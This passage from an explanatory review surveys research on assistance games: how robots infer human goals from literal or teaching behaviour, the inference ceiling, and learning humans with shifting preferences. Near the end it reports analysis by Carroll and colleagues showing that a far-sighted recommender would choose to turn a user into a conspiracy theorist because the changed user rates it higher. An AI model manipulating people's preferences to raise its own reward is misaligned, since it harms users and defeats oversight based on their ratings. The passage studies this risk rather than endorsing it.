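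The soup-or-salad kitchen is small enough to work through by hand. With β = 5, equal odds of soup and salad, and no discounting, each choice is worth the value of her move plus the value of the robot's reply. A literal robot that sees her chop tomatoes assigns soup a probability of 0.665, so it purées them. If she wants salad and foresees this, tomatoes are worth only 1 to her, because the purée is useless. Spinach is worth 1.62, because the robot will respond with toast. She therefore chops tomatoes with probability 0.04 instead of 0.5. If she wants soup, she almost always chops tomatoes, so a robot that sees her do so now assigns soup a probability of 0.96. It still purées them, so her incentives don't change and another round of reasoning would produce the same numbers.

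### Cooking with four recipes

The full version of this kitchen, which Fisac and colleagues call ChefWorld, has three ingredients, each with two or three possible states. The pair earns a reward only by finishing the right recipe. In one demonstration, the human wants soup but the robot starts by believing she wants salad. On her second turn, she waits. A pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have used the turn to add spinach, so it switches to soup. A literal robot sees the same actions but fails to work out the recipe.

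Fisac and colleagues then solved games with four recipes, all equally likely at the start. The table gives the probability that the pair cooks the right one.

| The human's rationality | Literal human and robot (IRL) | Pedagogic human, pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

The literal pair fails 29% of the time even when the human never makes a mistake, because efficient cooking often leaves the recipe ambiguous. At β = 2.5, a pedagogic human and a pragmatic robot do about as well as a literal pair whose human makes no mistakes, and at β = 5 they do much better. At β = 1, the human's actions are so erratic that teaching barely helps.

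These numbers compare two human-robot pairs. In both, the human is a program, and the robot knows her β and works with exactly the kind of human it expects. The results therefore measure how much a pair gains when both sides reason this way, but not whether real people would reason this way.

*Help me help you* (Kumar and Steyvers, 2023) provides some evidence that people would teach. In the study, 80 pairs of people each played ten rounds of what amounts to an assistance game. One player had a secret goal, such as moving all the blue blocks to room C, and the other could move a block or pass. Carrying a blue block to room C fits six of the 48 possible goals. Removing a green block from on top of a blue one advances the goal just as much but tells the helper less, because it fits twelve. When people's first moves advanced the goal, they ruled out more of the other goals than randomly chosen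 moves that also advanced it. The helpers were cautious and passed on more than 40% of their first turns. The players' first moves fit the pedagogic model, but a player might also start with a blue block just because the instructions mention blue blocks. The helper was also a person, and people may signal less to a machine.

Machines can learn to be both teacher and learner without computing beliefs about beliefs. In *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani trained two simulated robot arms to stack blocks. If a green block lies next to a red one and the goal is to have the blue block near the green, bringing the blue block over leaves it near both, which makes the goal ambiguous. A good teacher carries the green block to the blue one instead. The training method gives each agent an extra reward whenever it can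 infer its own goal from its own movements. When both teacher and learner were trained this way, the learner learned faster and confused fewer goals, especially when demonstrations were scarce.

### Red and blue buttons

There can be more than one fixed point, for the same reason that either a ladle or a bowl could stand for soup. In Fisac and colleagues' example, a human presses a red or a blue button to get the robot to pick up a red or a blue object. Pressing blue for the blue object satisfies all four equations, and so does pressing blue for the red one, as long as the robot interprets the button the same way. As with the two lava plans, the result is wrong if the human follows one arrangement and the robot follows the other.

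Fisac and colleagues expect *focal points* to help. The economist Thomas Schelling used the term for solutions that people converge on because they stand out, such as meeting at noon. Matching colors stand out in the same way. But the four equations don't include the colors of the buttons, so the designer has to find out what people consider obvious and build it in. They leave this for later work.

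People also coordinate because they have learned the same conventions, which is easy to mistake for intuition. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, studied Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own and can give only a few hints. They calculated how often each played card would have failed if the hints had carried only their literal meaning. Human pairs failed 26.2 percentage points less often than that, but their games came from a website whose community publishes its conventions, so many of the players had probably studied the same ones. When people played with AI partners in other games, the gap was 6.2 points with an agent that ignored intent when hinting and reached 24.1 with agents that chose hints to prompt a particular action from the human. Such a gap shows that the partner's choices carried extra information,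 but not that the two players shared a convention.

Shafto and colleagues choose among solutions by starting the iteration from what a teacher would do if she weren't teaching, and keeping the fixed point it reaches. This works for tomatoes, because a cook who ignores the robot already behaves differently when she wants soup. It fails for the buttons, because someone with no robot in mind has no reason to press either one, so the buttons start out meaningless and remain so throughout the iteration.

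Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026), in *NestRL*, use a similar anchor to train robots. They write simple robot policies by hand, train simulated humans to adapt to them, then train the final robot to work with the simulated humans. They prove that no arbitrary code can arise at any stage, because such a code works only with a partner who uses it, and the hand-written policies don't use one. The proof relies on strong assumptions, including that each new learner can coordinate perfectly with every policy in the set below it. In a cooking game with three recipes, though, 25 human participants completed more tasks with the resulting robot than with its competitors.

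A fixed starting point doesn't guarantee the best equilibrium either. With β = 1, the soup-or-salad kitchen has two equilibria. In the first, the robot makes toast whatever the human does. She then has no reason to avoid tomatoes when she wants salad, so seeing tomatoes raises the robot's belief that she wants soup only to 0.59, and toast remains its best reply. In the second, the robot purées when it sees tomatoes. She then has a reason to avoid tomatoes when she wants salad, so the belief rises to 0.70, and puréeing is the best reply. The second equilibrium is worth more on average (1.56 versus 1.49), but reasoning that starts from a literal human ends at the first.

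### A ceiling on literal inference

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac identify games in which starting from a literal human does lead to the best equilibrium, and in a single round. Their robot moves after the human and reasons through a chain of four players:

- H0 is a literal human. She chooses noisily, with rationality β, according to what each action would be worth if she worked alone.
- R1 is a literal robot. It takes her for H0, updates its belief, and replies noisily, with a rationality coefficient βᴿ of its own.
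- H2 is a pedagogic human. She works out what R1 would conclude from each of her actions and how it would reply, and chooses accordingly.
- R3 is a pragmatic robot. It takes her for H2, updates its belief, and gives the best reply.

Only R3 acts, and the other three exist only in its calculations. To shorten those calculations, R3 plans as if both players will know the goal from the next step onward. This approximation is usually too optimistic, but it is exact in the games the theorem covers.

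The chain matters because of a limit on R1, which Lazarski (2026), in *One Step to Alignment*, a Princeton senior thesis, had presented a few months earlier. Suppose the human wants a goal with k best actions, all of which are also among the m best actions for a rival goal. If the robot's prior on her goal is p, then the most that R1 can come to believe in it after one such action, however rational it takes her to be, is

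m·p / (m·p + k·(1 − p))

In the kitchen, soup has one best action, salad has two, and p is one half, so the formula gives two thirds, the limit the literal robot reached there. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this limit the *inference ceiling*.

Their block game shows what the ceiling can cost. Two blocks already stand in a stack, and the human and the robot will each add one more. Goal A needs both new blocks at the side. Goal B needs one at the side and one on top. A correct block earns 1 and an incorrect one loses 1, so the pair's payoffs are:

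| She places | Robot places | Payoff if she wants A | Payoff if she wants B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side | Side | 2 | 0 |
| Side | Top | 0 | 2 |
| Top | Side | 0 | 2 |
| Top | Top | −2 | 0 |

As matrices, these are [[2, 0], [0, −2]] for A and [[0, 2], [2, 0]] for B. The rows are her choices and the columns are the robot's, both in the order side, top.

Suppose the human wants A, but the robot starts with a belief of 0.2 in A. A literal human who wants A always places her block at the side, and one who wants B does so half the time. When the literal robot sees a side block, its belief in A rises to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3. A second side block would then be worth 2 × 1/3 = 0.67 and a top block 2 × 2/3 = 1.33, so the robot puts its block on top and completes B. If she places hers on top instead, the robot is certain that she wants B and completes it with a side block. These are her only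 two moves, so the pair never builds A. The same thing happens for any prior on A below one third. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call such a robot incorrigible, meaning that nothing she can do on that turn will correct it.

The pedagogic human takes R1's reply into account. If βᴿ is 1, R1 follows a side block with another side block 34% of the time and a top block with another top block 12% of the time. When she wants A, a side block is therefore worth 0.68 to her and a top block −0.24. When she wants B, a side block is worth 1.32 and a top block 1.76. A rational human thus places a side block for A and a top block for B. The pragmatic robot accounts for this and answers either block with a side block, so the pair builds whichever goal she wants, from any prior strictly between 0 and 1. She doesn't need to be perfectly rational. At this prior and this βᴿ, a side block makes the pragmatic robot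 favor A once β exceeds about 2.7, whereas no value of β is enough for the literal robot.

### When one round is enough

Wang and colleagues warn that models that stop after a round or two of such reasoning often end up far from the optimal plan. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that stopping there loses nothing in what they call *action-separable* games. In these games, every goal has at least one action that H2 considers best for that goal and for no other, so no two goals share a signal. After any signal, the pair must also still be able to earn as much reward as if the robot had known the goal from the start.

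The proof considers the limit of full rationality, where H2 always sends a signal for her true goal and R3 becomes certain of it. R3 then does what a fully informed robot would do. Because the signal loses no reward, H2 and R3 earn the fully informed value whatever the goal is. No pair of policies can earn more, so theirs is optimal and therefore an equilibrium. The algorithm that checks the conditions and returns the signals takes time proportional to the product of the numbers of goals, human actions and robot actions. It needs far less computation than solving the four equations of Fisac and colleagues in general, even with the faster planning method that Malik and colleagues developed for them.

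The conditions exclude many games. Disjoint signals require at least as many human actions as goals. The office-supplies game fails this condition because θ can take any value between 0 and 1 and the human has only three actions. It also fails the condition of free signaling, since the woman with θ = 0.49 gives up 0.02 to make one of each item. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave open the case where one action is best for several goals, so that it rules out some goals but doesn't identify the right one. Their block game meets the conditions only after the first two blocks have been placed, since the first block looks the same for either goal.

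How close H2 must be to full rationality for her signal to be clear depends on R1's rationality, βᴿ. If R1 never made mistakes and its prior on A were below one third, it would complete B whatever she did. H2 would then gain nothing from either placement, and her choice would carry no information. The signal exists only because R1 sometimes completes A by mistake, and does so slightly more often after a side block. As βᴿ grows, these mistakes become rarer, and H2's advantage from signaling shrinks in proportion to exp(−κβᴿ), where κ = 2(1 − 3p)/(1 + p) and p is the prior on A. Her rationality β must therefore grow exponentially in βᴿ for the signal to stay clear. With p = 0.2, the advantage of a side block for A is about 0.0025 at βᴿ = 10, so β has to be well above 400. At βᴿ = 20, it has to be well above 300,000. When p is at least one third, β doesn't need to grow exponentially. If βᴿ instead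 shrinks toward zero, β has to grow faster than 1/βᴿ.

A designer can set βᴿ to a moderate value such as 1, as Lazarski and Fernández Fisac do in their simulations. But βᴿ describes a robot that the human is assumed to imagine, and no people took part in the simulations. It seems unlikely that anyone placing a block makes this calculation. The robot's inference only requires people to act as if they had, so that those who want B tend to place their block on top. If a person who wants B gives the robot no thought, she places her block at the side half the time, and in those cases the pragmatic robot builds A.

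## Third view: the robot should take behaviour at face value

A robot that expects hints and gets ordinary behavior typically fails by building A for someone who wanted B. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) note that a robot often cannot tell whether a person is pedagogic (teaching it) or literal (just doing the task). They ask which assumption is safer to get wrong, and conclude that the robot should assume the human is literal.

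In Milli and Dragan's example, a robot knows that it may walk on the pavement and has to learn whether it may also walk on the grass. Suppose it considers both answers equally likely. If grass is allowed, a literal human takes the grass or the pavement equally often, while a pedagogic human always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. When a literal robot sees someone take the pavement, it lowers its belief that grass is allowed from one half to one third. A pragmatic robot (which they call the "pedagogic robot") lowers it to zero, because a pedagogic human would have taken the grass if it were allowed. The literal robot has learned too little if the person was teaching, but if she wasn't, the pragmatic robot may now be permanently certain of something false.

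### Ranking the four pairs

Either human can meet either robot, which makes four pairs. Let U(H, R) be the expected shared payoff of a human policy H and a robot policy R. Milli and Dragan prove that in any game with a shared payoff

U(H_ped, R_prag) ≥ U(H_ped, R_lit) ≥ U(H_lit, R_lit) ≥ U(H_lit, R_prag)

The proof has one line for each inequality:

- U(H_ped, R_prag) ≥ U(H_ped, R_lit), because the pragmatic robot plays its best response to the pedagogic human.
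- U(H_ped, R_lit) ≥ U(H_lit, R_lit), because the pedagogic human's policy is an improvement, meaning that with a literal robot it earns at least as much as the literal human's policy.
- U(H_lit, R_lit) ≥ U(H_lit, R_prag), because the literal robot plays its best response to the literal human.

The ranking requires the robot to play exact best responses, but it only requires the human to do no worse than before. It still holds if she teaches clumsily or misses the most informative demonstration, and it holds whether the payoff is reward or the accuracy of the robot's guess about the reward.

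The robot is wrong about the human in two of the four pairs: the literal robot with a pedagogic human, and the pragmatic robot with a literal human. According to the ranking, the first pair does at least as well as the second on any task. The condition on the human can fail, though, because someone who tries to teach but misunderstands how the robot learns may confuse it more than if she had ignored it.

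### Routes over colored tiles

To test the ranking on people, Milli and Dragan reused data that Ho, Littman and colleagues had collected for *Showing versus Doing* (2016). Sixty people recruited online moved through small grids to a goal worth 10 points. The grids had orange, purple and cyan tiles, and each color was either safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points), which gives eight possible reward functions. The participants knew which colors were safe. One group did the task for a bonus. The other group earned the same bonus but also heard that another person would watch their route and then cross a different grid, with this learner's points added to theirs.

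The people who were only doing the task took efficient routes. Those who were teaching walked over several safe colors and returned to squares they had already visited, on average 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 for the others. Extra steps on safe squares carried no penalty, and the two groups earned about the same. Ho and colleagues also found that even a standard IRL algorithm recovered the reward better from the teachers' routes. These teachers therefore met the condition that the ranking places on the human.

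Milli and Dragan gave both groups' routes to a literal robot and a pragmatic robot, and measured how often each robot's best guess was the true reward function. The pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who were only doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were teaching, as the theorem predicts. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the pragmatic robot with the teachers, although the theorem predicts the opposite. That difference was not statistically significant, so the experiment shows only that the pragmatic robot lacked its expected advantage with the people it was designed for, not that the literal robot is better with them. The pragmatic robot did have that advantage with simulated teachers who followed the pedagogic model exactly, so the problem was that real people departed from the model.

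Milli and Dragan suspected that some of the teachers were not really teaching. The literal model fit better for 89.7% of the people who were just doing the task, but the pedagogic model fit better for only 70.0% of the teachers. When they simulated a population in which 70% taught, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. They also tried a model in which each person mixes the two styles from step to step. The mixture that best fit the whole group was half and half, but the best mixtures for individuals varied widely. When they used the individual mixtures, the pragmatic robot's accuracy again fell to 90%.

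This explains only part of the result, as Milli and Dragan acknowledge. A drop of about ten points would still have left the pragmatic robot ahead of the literal one, so people must also have departed from the model in ways that nobody had identified. The other experiment by Ho and colleagues may contain an example. People showing a partner which of three squares held the reward tended to swerve on their way to one of the squares, which the pedagogic model did not predict. For Milli and Dragan, these unknown departures are the main reason to prefer the literal robot.

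### Better predictions, worse inferences

An obvious remedy is to give the pragmatic robot a better model of people. Milli and Dragan tried this with the half-and-half mixture, which predicted the teachers' steps far better than either pure model, but the robot's guesses did not improve. They then proved that a model can predict behavior better and still be worse for inferring rewards. Their proof is an example with two possible rewards, three possible actions and nine observations:

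| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times observed when the reward is θ₁ | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Times observed when the reward is θ₂ | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Both models' probabilities for θ₁ | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Model 1's probabilities for θ₂ | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Model 2's probabilities for θ₂ | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Multiplying the probabilities of the nine observed actions gives (2/3)⁶(1/3)³ for model 1 and (2/3)⁴(1/3)⁵ for model 2, so model 1 predicts the data four times better. Now let a robot use each model to infer the reward from the action, starting from equal odds. Under both models, x₁ can only come from θ₁ and x₃ only from θ₂, so only the three observations of x₂ matter. Model 1 gives the true reward a probability of one half each time, and the product is 1/8, or 0.125. Model 2 gives it one third once and two thirds twice, and the product is 4/27, or 0.148. Model 2 therefore infers the rewards better.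 (The paper prints an exponent that is one too high here, which would reverse the result, but its own data give 4/27.)

The example is less troubling than it looks. Model 1 matches the observed frequencies exactly, and it does worse on inference only because the robot starts with equal odds on θ₁ and θ₂, although θ₂ accounts for six of the nine observations. Model 2's error happens to compensate for that bad prior. With a prior of one third on θ₁ and two thirds on θ₂, model 1 would do better on inference too, by 0.148 to 0.128.

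However, the general claim doesn't depend on a bad prior. A model that is badly wrong about which tomato a cook picks up first will predict her actions poorly, but this error won't affect its inference about whether she is making soup or salad. A rival model may get the tomatoes right but be slightly wrong about the spinach, which does affect the inference. Designers therefore can't choose a model of the human by its predictive accuracy alone. They could instead fit the model to make the inferred rewards as accurate as possible, but Milli and Dragan note that this is a harder optimization problem, because each inference depends on what the model predicts for every other possible reward.

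### How many people have to teach?

The ranking compares two robots that meet different people, and the literal robot's mistaken pair ranks higher partly because its human is a teacher. But the designer has to choose one robot, and the mixture of people will be the same whichever robot they choose. The designer therefore needs to know how much the pragmatic robot gains with people who teach, how much it loses with people who don't, and how common each kind of person is. The theorem guarantees that neither the gain nor the loss is negative, but it does not determine their sizes.

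The block game, in which the human and the robot each add one block to complete shape A or shape B, is small enough to calculate the average payoff for each pairing of human and robot. If the prior on A is 0.2, as before, and the human makes no errors, a literal robot that always gives its best reply completes B whatever she does. The pair earns 2 when she wants B and 0 when she wants A, an average of 1.6 whether she is literal or pedagogic. The pragmatic robot always places its block at the side. With a pedagogic human, it earns 2 every time. With a literal human, it earns 2 if she wants A but an average of only 1 if she wants B, because half the time she also places her block at the side, so its overall average is 1.2.

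These payoffs of 2, 1.6, 1.6 and 1.2 agree with the ranking. But the pragmatic robot gains 0.4 with a teacher and loses 0.4 without one, so it does better on average as soon as more than half of people teach. If 70% did, it would average 1.76. The share it needs depends heavily on the prior:

| Prior on A | Literal robot, either human | Pragmatic robot, pedagogic human | Pragmatic robot, literal human | Share of teachers at which the robots tie |
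|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.90 | 2.00 | 1.05 | 89% |
| 0.20 | 1.60 | 2.00 | 1.20 | 50% |
| 0.30 | 1.40 | 2.00 | 1.30 | 14% |

When the robot has good reason to expect B, it should need strong evidence that people teach before it treats a side block as a signal for A. When the prior is one third or higher, the literal robot can also answer every move with a side block, so the choice between the two robots no longer matters.

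The ranking therefore supports the literal robot only for a designer who knows nothing about the users and wants to limit the worst case, since that robot's worst case of 1.6 is better than the alternative's 1.2. A designer who can estimate how many users teach should use that estimate, and in this game the literal robot would often be the wrong choice.

### Control without a correct model

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot has an advantage over a literal one even if its model of the human is wrong. They think the pragmatic robot responds more to what she does, which gives her more control over the outcome, whereas a literal robot tends to be overconfident about her goal.

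The block game supports their point about control. The pragmatic robot always places its block at the side, so the human alone decides the shape. She makes A by placing her block at the side and B by placing it on top. This holds for any prior, whether or not she is teaching. With the literal robot, she doesn't have this control when the prior on A is below one third.

But control did not bring the literal human more reward. At a prior of 0.2, she averages 1.2 with the robot that gives her full control and 1.6 with the robot that gives her none. With the first robot, she decides the shape without knowing it, so when she wants B she picks the wrong move half the time. If she played again, she might notice this and put her block on top, whereas no amount of experience would get her A from the literal robot. The value of the extra control therefore depends on whether people discover it, and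 Lazarski and Fernández Fisac did not test that with people.

The example also doesn't show that pragmatic robots give people more control in general. The robot gives her more control here by making the same move every time, which a robot with no model of her could also do. In the lawn example, walking on the grass convinces both the literal and the pragmatic robot that grass is allowed. If a belief of one third is too low for the literal robot to risk the grass, both robots also respond in the same way to walking on the pavement. The pragmatic robot then gives people no extra control, and it draws a stronger conclusion that may be false.

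### Simulated cooks and twelve volunteers

Malik and colleagues had already compared matched and mismatched pairs in simulation, in a cooking game with three ingredients and four recipes. They varied whether the human taught, whether she made Boltzmann-rational errors, and which kind of human the robot expected. The table gives the percentage of games in which the pair made the right recipe.

| The human | Pragmatic robot, expects no errors | Pragmatic robot, expects errors | Literal robot, expects no errors | Literal robot, expects errors |
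|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaches, no errors | 100 | 100 | 100 | 75 |
| Teaches, makes errors | 96 | 97 | 97 | 75 |
| Doesn't teach, no errors | 74 | 69 | 70 | 67 |
| Doesn't teach, makes errors | 36 | 41 | 38 | 48 |

The human's behaviour mattered much more than the robot's. Averaged over the four robots, pairs succeeded 93% of the time when the human taught and 55% when she didn't. Averaged over the four humans, three of the robots succeeded about 76% of the time, while the literal robot that expected errors succeeded 66% of the time. Small differences in the table are probably noise. For instance, a pragmatic robot scored 74% with the literal human who makes no errors, while the literal robot that expects no errors scored 70%, even though it is by definition the best response to her.

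Among robots that expect no errors, the literal one did as well with a teacher as the pragmatic one. Among robots that expect errors, the pragmatic one scored 22 points more than the literal one with an error-prone teacher and 7 or 8 points less with an error-prone human who didn't teach. On those figures, the pragmatic robot would do better on average if more than about a quarter of people taught, compared with half in the block game.

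Malik and colleagues also ran what they call a very preliminary pilot study with 12 people, most of them young men with technical backgrounds. Each participant cooked with two virtual robots, one pragmatic and one literal, and had two moves to finish a recipe that the robot did not know. Participants heard in advance that one robot was a "student" that expected teaching and the other an "observer" that would just watch. Overall, participants finished more recipes with the pragmatic robot, but the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.08). The pragmatic robot did clearly better when there were five possible recipes, and the two robots did about equally well when there were two, three or four. Ten of the 12 participants preferred the pragmatic robot.

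Many participants reported behaving the same way with both robots. One said she was "picking her ingredients to eliminate the wrong recipes as quickly as possible" whichever robot she had. This suggests that people may teach even when they have no reason to expect the robot to notice, which would favor pragmatic robots. But the participants knew they were in a study about robots that learn, and a two-move task makes teaching easy. Participants in the tile experiment believed their learner was a person, so neither study shows how people treat a machine they use every day.

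### Do people teach machines?

Later research suggests that many people do adapt their behaviour for a machine that learns, but often in ways that the pedagogic model doesn't describe. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviews 20 papers in which people interacted with robots they could influence. In some of them, the robot followed a script and learned nothing, but its gaze and responsiveness made it seem to be learning. People still modified their demonstrations, exaggerated their actions and adjusted their timing. The share of people who teach may therefore depend on how the robot looks and behaves, which designers can partly control.

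People teach robots in many different ways. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Teaching is a Process*, showed 34 people videos of a cleaning robot and a robotic arm as they learned, and asked how they would help. Some would have demonstrated the task, while others would have praised or punished the robot, corrected its last attempt, or given it a map. Some would have deliberately done nothing, to avoid disturbing what it had learned. A pragmatic robot could misread this inaction. In one optimal plan that Malik and colleagues computed, a human who wants soup prepares tomatoes and a human who wants a sandwich waits, so the robot takes waiting as a request for a sandwich. However, the participants in *Teaching is a Process* only described what they would do and never interacted with a robot.

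People who use recommendation systems have a more everyday reason to teach. Someone may want to watch a video but avoid clicking on it because she doesn't want a feed full of similar ones. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) calls such a user strategic, and reports from an online experiment that users adapt their behavior to shape what they see later. According to *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), users base these choices on "folk theories" of how the algorithm works. If a user's theory is wrong, she is tailoring her behavior to a learner that works differently from the real one, and Milli and Dragan's proof may fail at the step that requires her to improve on literal behavior.

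A series of experiments with the ultimatum game tested whether people plan such lessons. In this game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reported five studies in which people changed their behavior when their choices would train an AI. In *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, an article from Washington University in St. Louis, Kool cautioned that participants may simply have followed their natural tendency to reject unfair offers, rather than trying to teach the AI. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025), the team found that participants rejected unfair offers even though they could have maximized their present and future earnings by accepting them. This suggests that they relied more on intuition than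 on the planning that the pedagogic model assumes.

The same team's third paper, *Opting In?* (2026), points to a mixed population like the one that Milli and Dragan suspected. Most participants agreed to let their choices train an AI, but most also chose not to read how the AI would use those choices. Those who agreed without reading behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read the information rejected more unfair offers. Because participants chose whether to read, the two groups may have already differed. Either way, a robot that assumed everyone was teaching it would have been wrong about most of the people who had agreed to train it.

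Milli and Dragan suggest leaving the robot simple and helping the human teach. Two robotics studies support this. *Training People to Reward Robots* (2025) found that guidance improved novices' demonstrations, including on tasks they hadn't been trained on. In *Training Humans to Teach Robots* (2026), Sun, Zhu and Howard ran a controlled study with 20 novices, using augmented reality to train some of them to give demonstrations that a robot can learn from. Even after the guidance was removed, robots taught by the trained novices succeeded more often than robots taught by the untrained ones, by 63 percentage points on a block task and 55 on a longer one. In these studies, though, people were teaching movements, and everyone knew what counted as success. It may be harder to train people to teach a robot what they want, because the trainer, like the robot, doesn't know what that is.

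## Fourth view: there may be no fixed reward to learn

The solutions so far all treat θ as a fixed quantity that the person knows and the robot has to learn. Some researchers reject that premise and argue that she may still be discovering θ, that θ may change while the robot is helping, or that no single θ describes what she cares about.

If they are right, more data won't solve the problem. Random errors average out over many observations, but a robot that fits one fixed reward to someone who doesn't have one grows more confident in a reward that isn't hers. J, the expected return that the best joint plan maximizes, also has no definite value until somebody decides which reward to use to calculate it.

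### Finding out by trying

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* makes the mildest of these changes. The reward is still fixed, but the human learns it only from experience. In a multi-armed bandit, a player repeatedly picks one of several "arms," each of which gives random rewards around its own unknown average. In the assistive version, the human suggests an arm each round, the robot pulls that arm or a different one, and the human sees the resulting reward. The robot sees her suggestions but not the rewards. Regret is the reward the pair loses by not always pulling the best arm.

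If she knew the averages and only occasionally suggested the wrong arm, the robot could pull whichever arm she had suggested most often, and its total expected regret would stay bounded however long they played. With someone who is still learning, the same robot can keep choosing the worse arm forever. Suppose a woman always values tea at 0.4, and values a cup of coffee at 1 if she enjoys it and 0 if she doesn't. She would enjoy 80% of cups, but she has never tried coffee and considers every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. Each day she asks for the drink that looks better so far. The robot serves the drink she has asked for most often, or her latest request if there is a tie.

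Coffee starts with an expected value of 0.5, so she asks for it. One time in five she dislikes the first cup, and her estimate drops to one third. The next day she asks for tea and gets it. Drinking tea teaches her nothing about coffee, so she keeps asking for tea, and the robot takes her steady requests as evidence that she likes tea best. From then on, the pair loses an average of 0.4 a day. A robot that knew she was learning would occasionally bring her coffee, less and less often but never stopping entirely. The paper proves that such a robot can bring the average regret down to zero, provided that she most often suggests whichever arm has given the best rewards so far. To do this, the robot has to serve her a drink she didn't ask for, which is awkward for an assistant.

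The experiments used simulated humans, four arms that each gave a reward of 1 or 0, and games of 50 rounds. The table shows how much the robot changed the total reward compared with leaving the human alone.

| How the human learns | Robot models her learning correctly | Robot assumes she already knows her reward |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best arm so far, with occasional random picks | +2.13 | −3.95 |
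| Repeats an arm after a win, switches after a loss | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks each arm as often as she thinks it is the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favors arms that might turn out to be good | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Learns almost optimally | −0.71 | −1.50 |

The human who switches after every loss never settles on the best arm by herself, yet she gained the most from help. The robot can infer exactly whether the last arm gave a reward from her next suggestion, so it can do the learning for her. With its help, her regret was 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unaided learner. Informative behavior is therefore valuable even when the human isn't trying to teach. But the robot needs to know how the human learns. The human in the first row did worse than she did alone with every robot that assumed she learned some other way.

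Lawrence Chan, the paper's first author, later assessed it in *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*. Chan still values the central result, which is that a robot can stop a person from finding out what she likes if it ignores the fact that she is learning. But Chan worries that the setting is too simple to be interesting. The paper also gave no clear route to practical algorithms, because the robot's policies came from black-box optimization. Chan now thinks a small test with human data would have been worth more than most of the other theorems.

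There is a little evidence from people. Pandya, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits*, paired people with various AI agents and found that a team could do better than either the person or the agent playing alone, but that an agent that did well alone was not necessarily a good partner. Koller, Patten and Vincze (2021), in *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings*, extended the model to people who avoid risk, but they made the rewards observable, which removes much of the original difficulty.

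### Which Bob should the robot please?

Learning about a fixed taste is different from acquiring a new one. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let θ change from step to step, with a transition rule

T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

so the next θ can depend on what the robot does. They interpret θ broadly, as anything in a person's state of mind that affects how they rate the robot's actions.

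In their main example, an AI system decides at each step whether to show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. If it shows them, he becomes a conspiracy theorist or remains one. If it doesn't, he returns to his natural state. Natural Bob rates each step at 10 if the system shows him nothing and −100 if it shows him conspiracies. Conspiracist Bob rates the same steps at −100 and 100. Each Bob applies his ratings to every step, including steps at which he would be the other Bob. Over two periods, starting from natural Bob, the totals are:

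| The system shows conspiracies in | Natural Bob's total | Conspiracist Bob's total | Total if each period is rated by the Bob of that moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither period | 20 | −200 | 20 |
| The second only | −90 | 0 | −90 |
| The first only | −90 | 0 | −200 |
| Both | −200 | 200 | 0 |

If the earlier Bob's preferences count, the system should show him nothing. If the later Bob's count, it should show him conspiracies in both periods, and he will approve. The rule in the last column, which looks like a fair compromise, agrees with the earlier Bob over two periods. Over three, it favors conspiracies, because showing them throughout earns 100 and showing him nothing earns 30. Recommender systems that maximize clicks over time come closest to following this rule. Carroll and colleagues prove that in a simple class of such problems, if a changed person can be kept happier on average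 than an unchanged one, a system that plans far enough ahead will always choose to change them.

Dismissing the later Bob's preferences because the system created them would also mean dismissing the later Diana's in another example from Carroll and colleagues. Diana is lying tired on the couch and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her. Once it has nudged her into exercising, she is glad, and wants it to keep nudging her even when she is tired. Many people would side with the earlier Bob and the later Diana, but no rule that looks only at states, actions, rewards and transitions can do both, because these are identical in the two problems. The cases differ in whether the influence is legitimate, which the model doesn't represent.

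Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose ratings count. An assistance game that fixes θ at the start, applied to someone whose tastes change, would follow the rule that always uses the initial ratings. If Bob had started as a conspiracy theorist, the system would work to keep him one. The rule can also make people miserable. Derek, a character adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, longs to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that follows his original wish pushes him into poetry and keeps him there.

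Using the final ratings is worse, since the system can then choose its own judge. Carroll and colleagues see a resemblance to RLHF, in which people rate an answer only after reading it. Their most cautious rule allows a policy π only if every possible self likes it at least as well as inaction:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ

Here EU_θ is the expected total reward as measured by θ, and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. The rule protects Bob but leaves Diana on the couch. Each of the eight rules either invites unwanted influence or forbids too much. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people often manage, without any theory, to help friends whose wishes change.

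*Constructive Alignment* (2026) takes the objection further. It argues that people construct their preferences partly through interaction, at several levels and over different time spans, so it is unclear which level a robot should obey. A system designed only to satisfy expressed preferences could also score well by shaping them. In the bottom row of Bob's table, for example, the plan that natural Bob likes least gets a perfect score from the Bob that the plan produces.

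### Two jobs that she cannot rank

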